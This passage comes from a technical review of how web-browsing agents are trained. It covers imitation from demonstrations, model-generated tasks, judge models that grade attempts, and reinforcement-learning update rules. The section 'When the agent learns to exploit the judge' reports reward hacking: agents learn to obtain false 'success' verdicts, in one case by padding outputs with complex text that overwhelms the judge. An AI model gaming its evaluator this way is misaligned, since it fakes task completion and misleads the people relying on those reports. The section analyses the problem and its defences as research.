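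Repetition was still the main problem in 2026. Tang and colleagues examined 100 runs of their 4B agent on live websites. In 29 of them, the agent clicked the same spot at least four times while the page stayed the same. In another 22 it went back three or more times, and 20 ended with at least five scrolls in a row. Together these make up 71% of the sample. That probably overstates how often repetition made the agent fail, because only 11 runs counted as completed in this analysis, whereas the agent's measured success rate was 33.3%. Some of the runs labelled as loops had presumably succeeded.

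Gupta, Wolters and colleagues found in *MolmoWeb* that part of the problem is how the agent picks its actions. Their agent scored 61.4% on WebVoyager when it always took the most probable action and 68.5% when it chose with some randomness. The deterministic version could get stuck repeating clicks or scrolls that had already failed. Some randomness gets the agent out of some of these loops, but it does not teach the agent to recognize them.

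### People or stronger models as demonstrators

Recordings come mainly from people doing the task while software logs their clicks and keystrokes, or from a stronger model doing it, in which case the method is also called distillation.

Good human recordings are scarce, and ordinary browsing logs can't replace them. According to *AutoWebGLM* (Lai, Yao and colleagues, 2024), privacy rules put most logs out of researchers' reach. In the logs researchers can get, it is difficult to separate useful clicks from stray ones or to tell whether the person finished the task, and labelling the purpose of every step takes a lot of work. Lai and colleagues instead built about 10,000 recordings with a mix of human and model labour.

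Gupta and colleagues, mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, paid crowdworkers to make 36,000 new recordings. A browser extension captured every action and screenshot, and the workers ticked off parts of the task as they went. Another person reviewed each recording.

To test which source is better, the team collected 2,700 recordings from people and 2,700 from a model, using the same task instructions, and trained the same agent on each set.

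| Demonstrator | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.4% | 9.0% | 19.8% |
| Model | 53.0% | 16.8% | 24.4% |

The model's recordings were better on all three benchmarks. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people explore more, especially on unfamiliar sites, so their recordings contain detours. The model also read the accessibility tree, so it could go straight to the right element. In the full dataset, human recordings average 20.8 steps, compared with 11.4 for those from the single-model system.

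This weighs somewhat against the idea that agents need to see more recoveries. The detours in human recordings presumably include many wrong turns and corrections, yet the student learned less from those recordings. There may be other reasons for this. The team generated the reasoning for the human recordings afterwards, and it may have matched the actions less well. The human recordings also contain types of action that the model-made ones lack and that were hard for the student to learn.

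A stronger model can be a worse teacher. Lù and Reddy found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than the older Gemini 3 Pro on WebArena (53.8% against 51.2%), but its recordings produced a much weaker student (27.0% against 36.2%). The form of the recordings also matters. Qwen3.5-9B scored 31.0% without training, 41.5% after training on recordings from Gemini 3 Pro with a low limit on its thinking, and 24.4% after training on recordings made with a high limit. The researchers suspect that the teacher, when allowed more private thinking, wrote less of its reasoning into the visible text, which is all the student can learn from. Removing the written reasoning gave 33.6%. Cutting it off after 250 characters gave 26.8%, perhaps because the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

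### The best agents trained by imitation alone

Four recent projects make the strongest case for imitation. All of them trained small models without any reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Recordings used in training | Who or what produced them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3-Qwen3.5-9B | 2,322 | Gemini 3 Pro | WebArena: 41.5%, up from 31.0% |
| BrowserForge-9B | About 20,000 | An automated browser agent, with large models proposing tasks, judging and rewriting | Online-Mind2Web: 38.0%, up from 29.3% |
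| Fara-7B | 145,603 | Several cooperating OpenAI models | WebVoyager: 73.5%; Online-Mind2Web: 34.1% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 278,500 | Mainly Gemini 3 Flash and crowdworkers | WebVoyager: 78.2%; Online-Mind2Web: 35.3% |

The MolmoWeb total includes 116,000 short segments cut from the human recordings, so the number of separate recordings is closer to 162,000. Tang and colleagues collected 203,238 recordings, each on a different website, but kept only about 30% of the steps after filtering. They trained on 200,000 of those steps, roughly a tenth of all the steps they had collected.

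A3 (short for Agent-as-Annotators) used the fewest resources of the four. Gemini 3 Pro explored the WebArena websites, created 3,000 tasks, attempted them and judged the results. Training a 9B model on the 2,322 successful attempts took four to eight GPUs and made it perform as well as the 27B model from the same family without this training. The result ranks 21st on Steel.dev's WebArena leaderboard, where most systems use far larger models.

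The training tasks came from the same websites as the test tasks, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with those sites. But the student also improved from 33.3% to 51.5% on the basic tasks in WorkArena, which runs on business software that is not in its training data. That is good evidence that it learned something general about forms, menus and tables. On the longer, multi-part tasks in the same software, it improved only from 2.2% to 9.7%.

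Other groups have also improved models with similarly small training sets. *SynWeaver* (2026) raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on WebArena by 8 points with 822 recordings, though only to 19.9%. In *WebWorld* (2026), Qwen3-8B improved by 10.9% on the same benchmark. It was trained on the successful attempts out of 8,000 made in a simulated web, where a model predicts what each page would show.

The most detailed cost figures are for Fara-7B, a Microsoft model. Awadallah and colleagues estimate about $1 per recording when GPT-5 or o3 does the work, which would put the whole dataset at around $145,000. This figure is rough because it rests on 600 recordings averaging 19 steps, and most recordings in the dataset are much shorter and would cost less. But if the estimate leaves out failed attempts, the real cost per usable recording is higher. In every category the team lists, fewer than half the attempts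 passed the automatic checks, and for flight bookings only 3% did, or 11% with a commercial browser-hosting service. At $1 per attempt, A3's 3,000 attempts would cost about $3,000, plus the cost of 1,500 exploration runs.

MolmoWeb needed the most human labour of the four, and Gupta and colleagues trained it on 64 NVIDIA H100 processors. It scores highest of the four on WebVoyager, at 78.2%, and beats an agent built on GPT-4o, which scores 65.1%. However, these scores on live websites come from judge models and are probably too high. When people scored Fara-7B on WebVoyager, its success rate fell from 73.5% to 62%, and scores for the other agents in that comparison fell too.

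The BrowserForge result is the most relevant to reinforcement learning. Its 9B agent, trained purely by imitation, scored 38.0% on Online-Mind2Web, while GUI-Libra-8B, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 36.7%. Tang and colleagues conclude that their gain comes from the data rather than a more elaborate training method. The comparison between training methods is limited because the scores differ by only four tasks out of 300, the team did not train the same model both ways, and GUI-Libra used about 9,000 recordings, less than half as many as BrowserForge. Still, the result shows that an agent trained only by imitation can match one trained with reinforcement learning on live websites, given enough varied and well-cleaned recordings.

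### Has imitation run out?

The scores of 20% to 23% on WebArena-Lite came from training the open models of 2024 on about 1,000 recordings, and later researchers scored much higher without reinforcement learning. On GitLab, for example, Qi and colleagues' recordings hardly helped Llama-3.1-8B, while A3's recordings raised Qwen3.5-9B from 30.7% to 49.5%. The tests are not identical, but cloning clearly can teach a small model to use GitLab.

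Better recordings explain part of the progress in final scores, but much of it came from better starting models. Qwen3.5-9B scored 31.0% before imitation, already above the best cloned model in the 2024 experiments. Imitation then added 10.5 points, compared with 15.8 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Adding more recordings of the same kind also improves scores less and less. A3's score rose from 32.0% with 285 recordings to 37.0% with 715 and 40.2% with 1,430, but the last 892 added only 1.3 points. An earlier version of MolmoWeb scored 63.2% on WebVoyager with a tenth of its data and 68.5% with all of it. BrowserForge is a partial exception, since its first 100,000 training steps added 1.7 points and the second 100,000 added 6. This may be because its recordings all come from different websites, but two measurements on a 300-task benchmark are weak evidence.

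Imitation also depends on having a good teacher. A3's student scored about 10 points below Gemini 3 Pro, and MolmoWeb-8B scored 7 to 14 points below its main teacher across four benchmarks. A student can still beat its teacher, because filtering removes the teacher's failures and the student copies only its better work. Lù and Reddy point to an earlier project in which a 1.7B student beat a 235B teacher. But imitation still needs successful recordings, and there are none for tasks that no available teacher can do.

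The best argument for going beyond imitation is that agents trained by imitation already succeed sometimes at many tasks they usually fail, and training on a fixed set of someone else's recordings makes no use of those successes. MolmoWeb-8B completes 35.3% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in one attempt, but 60.5% in at least one of four. On WebVoyager the figures are 78.2% and 94.7%. Part of the gap arises because the judge sometimes passes failed attempts, and four attempts give it more chances to do so. Even so, the gap is large, and Gupta and colleagues think that a single wrong action often throws the agent off course on tasks it is able to do. Three attempts of at most 30 steps each also beat one attempt of up to 100 steps (86.2% against 78.2%), so starting again helped more than having extra steps to recover.

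## Where the training tasks and rewards come from

An agent trained by imitation often solves a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. To learn from its occasional successes, it needs many tasks and a way to tell which attempts worked. Both were scarce when researchers began training web agents with reinforcement learning.

Training tasks were scarce because WebArena is a benchmark, with 812 test tasks and no training set. The public demonstrations for WebArena-Lite cover only about 1,000 instructions, which Qi and colleagues considered far too few to train a strong agent. More instructions are easy to write, but they have to be varied, possible to complete on the site, and neither trivial nor far too hard for the agent.

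Grading the attempts is harder, because newly invented instructions and most tasks on live websites don't come with their own checks, as each WebArena task does. The reward then has to come from a model's evaluation of the attempt, which is sometimes wrong.

### WebRL's task loop

WebRL, the system of Qi and colleagues, makes new tasks out of the agent's failures. Training runs in phases:

1. The agent attempts the current instructions on the WebArena sites, and a reward model marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
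2. The failed instructions become seeds, from which GPT-4o writes new instructions.
3. A critic, which is a second model trained to estimate the agent's chance of success from a given page, scores each new instruction from its starting page. The system keeps those that score between 0.05 and 0.75.
4. People read what is left and remove instructions that are clearly unreasonable or impossible.
5. The next phase uses 500 of the remaining instructions, and the loop starts again.

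The limits in step 3 follow from the outcome reward, because the agent earns no reward on tasks it never completes and has little left to learn from tasks it almost always completes. The critic was trained on attempts marked 0 or 1, so its score is roughly a probability of success, and 0.05 means about one success in 20 attempts. But its only inputs are the instruction and the first page, so it probably can't distinguish a hard task from an impossible one that looks similar. This may be why the human check was still necessary.

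Some of the new instructions are clearer versions of old ones. For example, GPT-4o rewrote an instruction the agent had failed so that it asked explicitly for results at a "yearly interval". The agent could complete the clearer version, and practising on it helped with the original. Other new instructions are more complicated than their seeds. The agent fails many of these at first, and the failed ones become seeds for further instructions.

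Qi and colleagues credit this loop with much of WebRL's advantage over DigiRL, which trained on a fixed set of instructions. Llama-3.1-8B reached 42.4% on WebArena-Lite with WebRL and 30.3% with DigiRL. But DigiRL also used a different update rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks. The loop can also shift the balance between sites. During training, success on the map site rose and then fell, and the researchers suspect that progress on the two shop sites caused the drop.

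A later result suggests that the loop isn't essential on these websites. Wei and colleagues trained the same 8B model on the 647 WebArena tasks outside the test set, without writing any new ones, and reached 44.8%. That is only four more test tasks than WebRL completed, so the two systems perform about equally well. However, the fixed set has an advantage because many of its tasks come from the same templates as the test tasks. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) uses the same split of 647 training tasks and 165 test tasks. The split is a convenient standard, but extending it to a new website requires people to write both tasks and checks.

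### Letting a model propose the tasks

In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) used models instead of people to propose tasks and judge attempts. The proposer writes tasks, the agent attempts them in a browser, and the evaluator gives each attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. For a well-known site such as Amazon, the proposer gets only the site's name. For a lesser-known site, it can also get screenshots from people's browsing sessions. The evaluator sees the agent's final answer and the last three screenshots. PAE prompts existing models to act as proposer and evaluator, and trains only the agent. The agent learns by filtered behaviour cloning, which trains it to imitate its own attempts that the evaluator judged successful.

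The idea behind PAE is that recognising success is easier than achieving it. A model that can't find a product in a large shop may still be able to tell from a screenshot that the right product is in the basket.

The agents were versions of LLaVA-1.6, an open model that reads images, and were first trained on recordings from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. With Claude 3 Sonnet proposing tasks and evaluating the agents' attempts, PAE then raised the 7B agent's success rate on WebVoyager from 14.9% to 22.3% and the 34B agent's from 22.2% to 33.0%. On 500 tasks from 85 websites that the agents had never visited in PAE training, the 7B agent's success rate rose from 9.1% to 16.3%, so some of what it learned transferred to new websites.

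Claude 3 Sonnet also scored the WebVoyager test, so an agent could have gained points by learning what this model accepts. Two checks count against that explanation. Human reviewers judged 200 attempts per method and disagreed with the evaluator on 8.6% of them, and their success rates differed from the evaluator's by 1.7 points on average. The agent also improved from 18.0% to 24.6% on a simplified WebArena test of 208 tasks, where programs checked the results.

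The 7B agent improved about as much when weaker open models replaced Claude as proposer and evaluator. On the simplified WebArena test, it scored 26.0% with Qwen2-VL-72B, 23.1% with Qwen2-VL-7B and 24.6% with Claude, which are too close to rank. Qwen2-VL-7B could complete only 7.5% of the test tasks itself, yet training with its tasks and verdicts improved the agent from a starting score of 18.0%. This is good evidence that the agent was doing more than copying a stronger model.

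PAE also tested two other kinds of evaluator, and both did worse. In one, Claude scored each step separately, based on whether it brought the agent closer to the goal. The scores were too lenient, and the agent performed worse after training than before. In the other, Claude wrote a checking program for each task in the style of WebArena. These programs often contained made-up details, such as a web address that did not exist, which made it impossible for any attempt to pass.

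### WebGym's 292,000 tasks

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach to the shortage and collected almost everything already available. It merged ten task sets into 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites. About 98% of the original tasks came from two sources: InSTA-v3, which has roughly one task per website, and a set of 128,499 tasks that PAE generated for 13 websites. As a result, the 20 most common sites account for about half of WebGym's tasks, and the rest are spread across more than 127,000 sites.

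GPT-4o then wrote a rubric for each task, listing the facts that a successful attempt must establish and sorting them into groups. The number of facts is the task's difficulty. One task asks for an upcoming piano concert in the US or Canada by a Chopin Competition prize winner. Its rubric has two facts about eligibility, three about the pianist and four about the concert, for a difficulty of 9. If a task had at least two groups and one of them contained three or more facts, GPT-4o also wrote easier tasks from subsets of the groups. The piano task yielded five, including one that asks only about the pianist. The agent has a better chance of earning a reward on an easier task, and if the original task is possible, the easier ones should be too.

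The merged sets include the tasks of Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop, so those benchmarks aren't a fair test of an agent trained on all of WebGym. Bai and colleagues set aside 1,167 tasks for testing, each on a different website, and removed every other task on those sites from training. After training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model that reads screenshots, improved from 26.2% to 42.9% on this test. GPT-4o scored 27.1%, and GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 of the tasks. A gain of nearly 17 points on 1,167 tasks is far more than chance would explain. However, each reported score is the highest point on a curve of test results, which makes the trained models look slightly better than they are.

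The size of the collection explains only part of the gain. The table shows how the score rose as the team changed the setup.

| Training setup | Best test score |
|---|---|
| No training | 26.2% |
| Half of the subject areas, mostly medium and hard tasks | 31.0% |
| All subject areas, same mix of difficulty | 34.5% |
| Easy tasks only | 36.9% |
| Random sample of all tasks | 38.2% |
| Random sample, with a lower step limit | 42.9% |

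Variety in the tasks clearly helped. The run with half of the subject areas did worse because its tasks covered fewer kinds of website. It did not run out of new tasks, since it had about 150,000 to draw on and collected only 36,000 attempts. Concentrating on hard tasks was a mistake because there are relatively few of them, and scores started to fall once the agent had seen the same ones repeatedly. The largest single improvement among the trained models came from the step limit, which is unrelated to the choice of tasks. Bai and colleagues think a tighter limit directs learning towards efficient solutions.

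For OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues started from WebGym and removed tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks, tasks made by splitting larger ones, unstable websites and near-duplicates. They trained on about 2,200 tasks, less than 1% of the total, and collected about 54,000 attempts, or roughly 25 per task. The resulting 4B agent scored 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web. An agent can therefore improve a great deal without hundreds of thousands of tasks, but this doesn't prove that a small set is better, because the two projects used different models, update rules and tests.

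### Rewards from rules and from a trained model

The simplest source of rewards is a set of rules, such as WebArena's own checks, which Wei and colleagues used. Rules require no reward model, and the agent can't get a wrong answer accepted by arguing for it. But rules can be wrong, and someone has to write them for every task.

Qi and colleagues trained an 8B model to provide rewards for WebRL instructions that had no rule-based checks. To build its training data, they started with tasks that did have checks, including WebArena tasks outside the test set. They made variations by rewording instructions and changing details such as place names and products, and adjusted the checks to match. Agents trained with WebRL and other methods attempted these tasks, and the researchers used the checks to label the results, producing 12,200 examples.

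The reward model reads the instruction $I$, the list of actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and the HTML of the final page $o_T$. It leaves out earlier pages because they would take up too much space. Its output is "YES" or "NO", and the reward depends on which is more probable:

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(\text{YES} \mid I, a_1, \dots, a_T, o_T) > P(\text{NO} \mid I, a_1, \dots, a_T, o_T), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

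Qi and colleagues measured its accuracy by comparing its verdicts with the rule checks on the WebArena-Lite test tasks and with human labels on 100 sampled attempts.

| Judge | Agreement with rule checks | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B reward model | 80.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, same input | 71.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo with image descriptions | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4V | 71.2% | 70.5% |

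The small trained model was more accurate than the much larger prompted ones on both measures. With only 100 human-labelled attempts, its six-point lead could be partly due to chance, but its larger lead on the test tasks supports the same conclusion.

A judge with 80% accuracy can still produce many wrong rewards if the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time on both successes and failures, and the agent completes 20 of 100 tasks. The judge passes 16 of the 20 successes, but also 16 of the 80 failures, so half of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If the agent completes 50 tasks, the judge passes 40 successes and 10 failures, so only a fifth of the rewarded attempts are wrong. A judge that passes too many failures is therefore especially harmful early in training, when the agent completes few tasks.

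### Prompted judges

Live websites usually have no rule-based checks that could supply a reward, so most projects prompt a general-purpose model to judge each attempt. In WebGym, GPT-4o first selects the screenshots that contain relevant evidence, then checks the attempt against each part of the task's rubric. The attempt earns a reward only if it satisfies every part. If the task has a reference answer, that answer overrides the judge's decision.

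The supplement to *WebGym* gives an example of how the rubric helps. The agent had to find which food groups the Whole30 diet eliminates and why it eliminates each one. It listed the foods correctly but gave reasons only for the diet as a whole. A judge that saw only the task description passed the attempt. The judge failed it when given a rubric that listed the reasons as a separate requirement, and a person also failed it.

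Bai and colleagues tested the rubrics on 80 attempts labelled by people. Adding a rubric raised accuracy and precision (the share of passed attempts that really succeeded) for all three models they tried as judges. For GPT-4o, recall (the share of real successes that the judge passed) fell noticeably, because some rubrics were too strict. The researchers accept the lower recall because missing a success only wastes an attempt, while rewarding a failure teaches the agent to repeat it.

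OpenWebRL reduces the judge's work with a few simple rules. If the agent runs out of steps, never gives a final answer or hits a browser error, the attempt gets no success credit and the system doesn't call the judge at all. Otherwise, the judge sees the instruction, the final answer, three recent screenshots and a list of actions and their effects. The reward is

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if repeated formatting errors ended the attempt,} \\ 0 & \text{if the output otherwise broke the required format,} \\ J(\tau) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

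where $J(\tau)$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the judge times out, the system can drop the attempt from the update, so that a technical fault doesn't count against the agent.

The default judge was GPT-4.1. A typical training run called it 43,200 times, which cost about $545 in total, or 1.3 cents per call. A company can afford that, but it is a significant expense for a university group that needs to repeat the experiment with ten different settings.

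Yang and colleagues therefore trained a replacement, an 8B open model, on 12,500 attempts to reproduce GPT-4.1's reasoning and verdicts. Its verdicts matched GPT-4.1's on 89.8% of 500 new attempts, a higher rate than GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-32B or the 7B version of WebJudge achieved. This is partly to be expected, because it was the only one trained to imitate GPT-4.1. The figure measures how well it copies GPT-4.1, including GPT-4.1's mistakes.

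The more important test is whether an agent learns as much from the cheaper judge.

| Judge during training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Trained 8B judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |

The averages are almost identical. The agent trained with the 8B judge did 5 points worse on WebVoyager and about 5 points better on DeepShop. With 150 tasks, the DeepShop difference could easily be chance, while the WebVoyager difference is borderline. GPT-4o and o4-mini scored these benchmarks, so an agent that had only learned to get high scores from its training judge would have been less likely to do well.

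The 8B judge is less convincing on attempts by agents other than the one it was built for. On 1,302 such attempts in AgentRewardBench, its precision was 72.8%, so over a quarter of the attempts it passed were failures. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72.7%, below GPT-4o's 73.7% in the same table, although Yang and colleagues call the judge's score the best overall. They also note that these attempts lack the feedback messages the judge normally reads and use some unfamiliar actions, so its accuracy on OpenWebRL's own attempts is probably higher.

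### When the agent learns to exploit the judge

Yang and colleagues also tried Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge without further training. The agent's training rewards rose above those in the other runs, but its measured success on Online-Mind2Web ended up much lower. The agent had learned to get a "success" verdict without completing the task, a problem known as reward hacking.

It is a predictable result of optimising an imperfect measure. Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate, $s$ the share of successes that the judge passes and $f$ the share of failures that it passes. The average reward is then

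$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}] = p\,s + (1-p)\,f.$$

Training can raise this average by making the agent complete more tasks, which raises $p$, or fail in ways that the judge tends to miss, which raises $f$. It favours whichever is easier. Suppose that $p$ is 20%, $s$ is 80% and $f$ is 20%, which gives an average reward of 0.32. If the agent drifts towards confident but unsupported answers that the judge passes half the time, $f$ becomes 50%. Even if the true success rate drops to 15%, the average reward rises to about 0.55, so the reward curve alone would suggest that training was going well.

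A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of attempts can therefore be misleading, because training moves the agent towards attempts that the judge gets wrong. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use simulated apps, reports another case, in which an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex text that overwhelmed the judge and produced false passes. Adding a check on the style of the outputs stopped this.

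This seems to conflict with PAE, where a weak 7B evaluator was good enough. One likely explanation is that PAE only imitated attempts that passed, whereas OpenWebRL used a stronger update rule over 90 rounds, which gave its agent more opportunity to find the judge's weak points. PAE's agent was also much less capable, so it may rarely have been able to produce a convincing false answer. Neither paper tests these explanations.

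The judge that worked in OpenWebRL and the one that failed both had 8 billion parameters, so size was not the deciding factor. The successful one was trained on 12,500 attempts made during online training, which probably included many of the failures that this kind of agent produces. WebRL's reward model was also trained partly on attempts by WebRL's own agents.

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two other defences. ZeroGUI runs its judge several times and gives a reward only if every verdict is positive. If a judge passes 20% of failures and 80% of real successes, and its errors are independent, requiring three positive verdicts cuts the share of failures rewarded to 0.8%, but also cuts the share of successes rewarded to 51%. The benefit is smaller in practice, because a model that misreads a screenshot once is likely to misread it again. SmartSnap trains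 the agent to collect screenshots that prove it completed the task, which gives a small judge less to read. The survey still lists keeping judges reliable during prolonged training as an unsolved problem.

Using a stronger model doesn't make a judge fully reliable either. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents a judge that agrees with people much more often than the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge do, and that rarely passes an attempt people marked as a failure. Running the two older judges on the newer GPT-5.2 improved them only modestly, so most of the advantage came from how the new judge checks an attempt. The comparison measured agreement on finished attempts, but didn't test whether the judge would remain accurate against an agent trained to satisfy it.

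### Where proprietary models remain

Projects that release their weights, data and code often still depend on proprietary models somewhere in training. The table shows where.

| System | Who or what wrote the tasks | Source of rewards | Source of warm-start recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL | GPT-4o, with a human check | 8B model trained on rule-check labels | People |
| WebAgent-R1 | People | WebArena's checks | People |
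| PAE | Claude 3 Sonnet or Qwen2-VL | The same model | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| WebGym | Earlier task sets, expanded by GPT-4o | GPT-4o | None |
| OpenWebRL | Selected from WebGym | GPT-4.1, or an 8B judge trained on its verdicts | Qwen3-VL-235B, filtered by GPT-4.1 |

In their comparison of training methods, Wei and colleagues mark WebRL as the only one that needs outside training signals, because GPT-4 writes its new tasks and a separately trained reward model labels the attempts. Of the five systems in the table above, their own WebAgent-R1 relies least on outside help, but it still needs the 647 tasks and checks that people wrote. WebArena's original checks also use GPT-4 to grade some free-text answers, so a team that wants to avoid proprietary models has to replace that grading.

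PAE uses Qwen2-VL to propose tasks and evaluate attempts, so its reinforcement learning stage doesn't depend on proprietary models. The paper claims to remove that dependence completely, but the agent was first trained on recordings made by Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenWebRL used an open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as the teacher, but it used GPT-4.1 to select which of the teacher's attempts were good enough to copy.

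Teachers and task writers now look fairly easy to replace. Large open models can make the recordings, and PAE's results suggest that even a small open model can propose useful tasks. Judges are harder to replace, because the agent exploits their mistakes. OpenWebRL's 8B judge removes the cost of calling GPT-4.1 in every run, and labelling its 12,500 training examples would cost only about $160 at the same price per call. Anyone can keep using it after OpenAI retires GPT-4.1. But its standard for success still comes from GPT-4.1, and adapting it to a very different agent would probably require new labels.

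Newer open models may be able to judge without copying a proprietary one. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to write interactive web pages and tried Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B as locally run judges. It concludes that open judges can work if their verdicts match people's experience of the pages closely enough, but the weaker Qwen3.6-27B gave less accurate verdicts and worse training results. Another option is to generate the websites as well as the tasks, so that a program can check what happened without a judge model. *WebHarbor* (2026) cites AutoWebWorld, which builds synthetic websites of this kind. This restores the reliability of rule-based checks without people having to write each one, though an agent trained this way still has to cope with real websites.

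## Updating the model with a critic and stored experience

After an attempt receives its reward, the training system must determine which actions to make more likely. Filtered behaviour cloning gives every step of a successful attempt equal credit and discards failed attempts, so the model learns nothing from nine good clicks if a wrong tenth click makes the attempt fail.

WebRL uses a critic, a second model that also screens its new tasks. The system can judge whether an action helped by comparing the critic's estimates before and after it. WebRL also keeps earlier attempts in a replay buffer so that it can train on them again. Both the critic and the replay buffer come from older methods.

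### Advantage-weighted regression

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, wanted a reinforcement learning method that needed only ordinary supervised learning. They tested it on simulated bodies, including a humanoid that learns a spinning kick, and not on language models. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy makes a batch of attempts. These go into a replay buffer along with attempts by earlier versions, and the oldest ones eventually drop out.
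2. The system trains a value function $V(s)$ to predict the total reward that follows state $s$.
3. The policy clones the actions in the buffer, giving each one the weight

$$w(s,a) = \exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right), \qquad A(s,a) = R(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the total reward that followed the action, and the advantage $A$ is this reward minus the prediction. The constant $\beta$ controls how much the weights differ. With $\beta = 0.5$, an action with an advantage of 0.45 gets a weight of about 2.5, and one with an advantage of −0.05 gets about 0.9. Very large weights can make training unstable, so Peng and colleagues cap them.

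An older method, reward-weighted regression, uses $R$ in place of $A$. With rewards of 0 and 1, it would give a success on a trivial task the same weight as a success on a task the agent almost never completes. Subtracting $V$ gives a success from a state with a value of 0.9 an advantage of only 0.1, and a success from a state with a value of 0.1 an advantage of 0.9. Peng and colleagues found that this improved results considerably.

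The exponential comes from requiring the new policy to improve on the policy $\mu$ that produced the data while staying close to it. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they differ. The best policy under this constraint is proportional to $\mu(a \mid s)\exp(A(s,a)/\beta)$, and cloning with the weights above approximates it.

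Because the weights are always positive, the method can imitate a bad action only weakly but can't directly lower its probability. This matters when the buffer contains few good actions to imitate.

### DigiRL

*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou et al., 2024) adapted this approach to a 1.3B model that operates an Android phone from screenshots. The tasks included looking up a restaurant's menu and finding a product on a named shopping site, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the attempts. The phones were connected to the live internet, where a pop-up or a half-loaded page can ruin a good attempt, so a single outcome is a noisy measure of whether an action was sensible.

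DigiRL replaces the exponential weights with a simpler rule, which keeps the good actions, drops the rest and clones what is left. This did about as well as the best-tuned exponential weights and removed the need to choose $\beta$. Two value functions do the filtering. One estimates the chance of success from the instruction alone, and the system favours attempts whose outcome most exceeds this estimate, which are mainly successes on hard tasks. The other looks at the current screen and gives each step an advantage:

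$$A_t = g_t + (1-g_t)\left[V(s_{t+1}) + r_t - V(s_t)\right], \qquad g_t = \lambda^{T-t} R(\tau).$$

The term in brackets is the change in the estimated chance of success, plus any reward at that step. The term $g_t$ is zero if the attempt failed. If it succeeded, $g_t$ is largest at the last step $T$ and smaller at earlier steps, because $\lambda$ is below 1. DigiRL keeps a step if $A_t$ is greater than 1 divided by the maximum number of steps. With a limit of 10 steps, an action that raised the estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5 would pass this filter even in a failed attempt.

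On 96 shopping test tasks, the starting model, trained on human demonstrations, succeeded 17.7% of the time. Filtered behaviour cloning with fresh attempts reached 57.8%, and DigiRL reached 67.2%. On a more general set of tasks, the two methods scored 61.5% and 71.9%. DigiRL was about ten points ahead on both sets, though these are averages of only two runs each. The biggest change from the starting model was in recovery from mistakes. The starting model once opened voice input by accident and stayed there until it ran out of steps.

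### WebRL's objective

WebRL's new instructions in each phase create a risk of forgetting, because an agent that spends a phase on shop reports may get worse at using the forum. Qi and colleagues therefore penalise the policy $\pi_\theta$ for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy at the end of the previous phase. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left( r_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \right)\right].$$

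All of these quantities also depend on the instruction, which the formulas omit for brevity. The state $s_t$ is the current HTML and the list of past actions, and the reward $r_t$ is zero until the last step. The average of the logarithm over the actions that the policy chooses is the KL divergence between the two policies. If an action had a probability of 0.2 in the last phase and has 0.4 now, the penalty for choosing it is $\beta \log 2$, or about 0.07 when $\beta$ is 0.1. This is small compared with the reward of 1 for a successful attempt, so training can still double an action's probability if the action helps.

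A short derivation turns this objective into a target for each action. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected total from state $s$ onwards, counting both reward and penalties, and define

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}),$$

with $V^* = 0$ once the attempt is over. This assumes that the action determines the next page, as it does in WebArena. A standard result for objectives of this kind gives the best policy as

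$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right).$$

Taking logarithms, multiplying by $\beta$ and substituting the definition of $Q^*$ gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t) = A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

The left side measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the action is under the best policy than under the old one. The right side is the action's advantage. With $\beta = 1$, an advantage of 0.45 means the action's probability should rise by a factor of $e^{0.45}$, or about 1.57, so an action with a probability of 0.2 should end up at 0.31. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same action should end up at 0.49.

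### The loss and its gradient

WebRL trains the policy to satisfy this equation as closely as possible, by minimising the squared difference between its two sides:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \nu}\left[\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - A(s,a)\right)^2\right],$$

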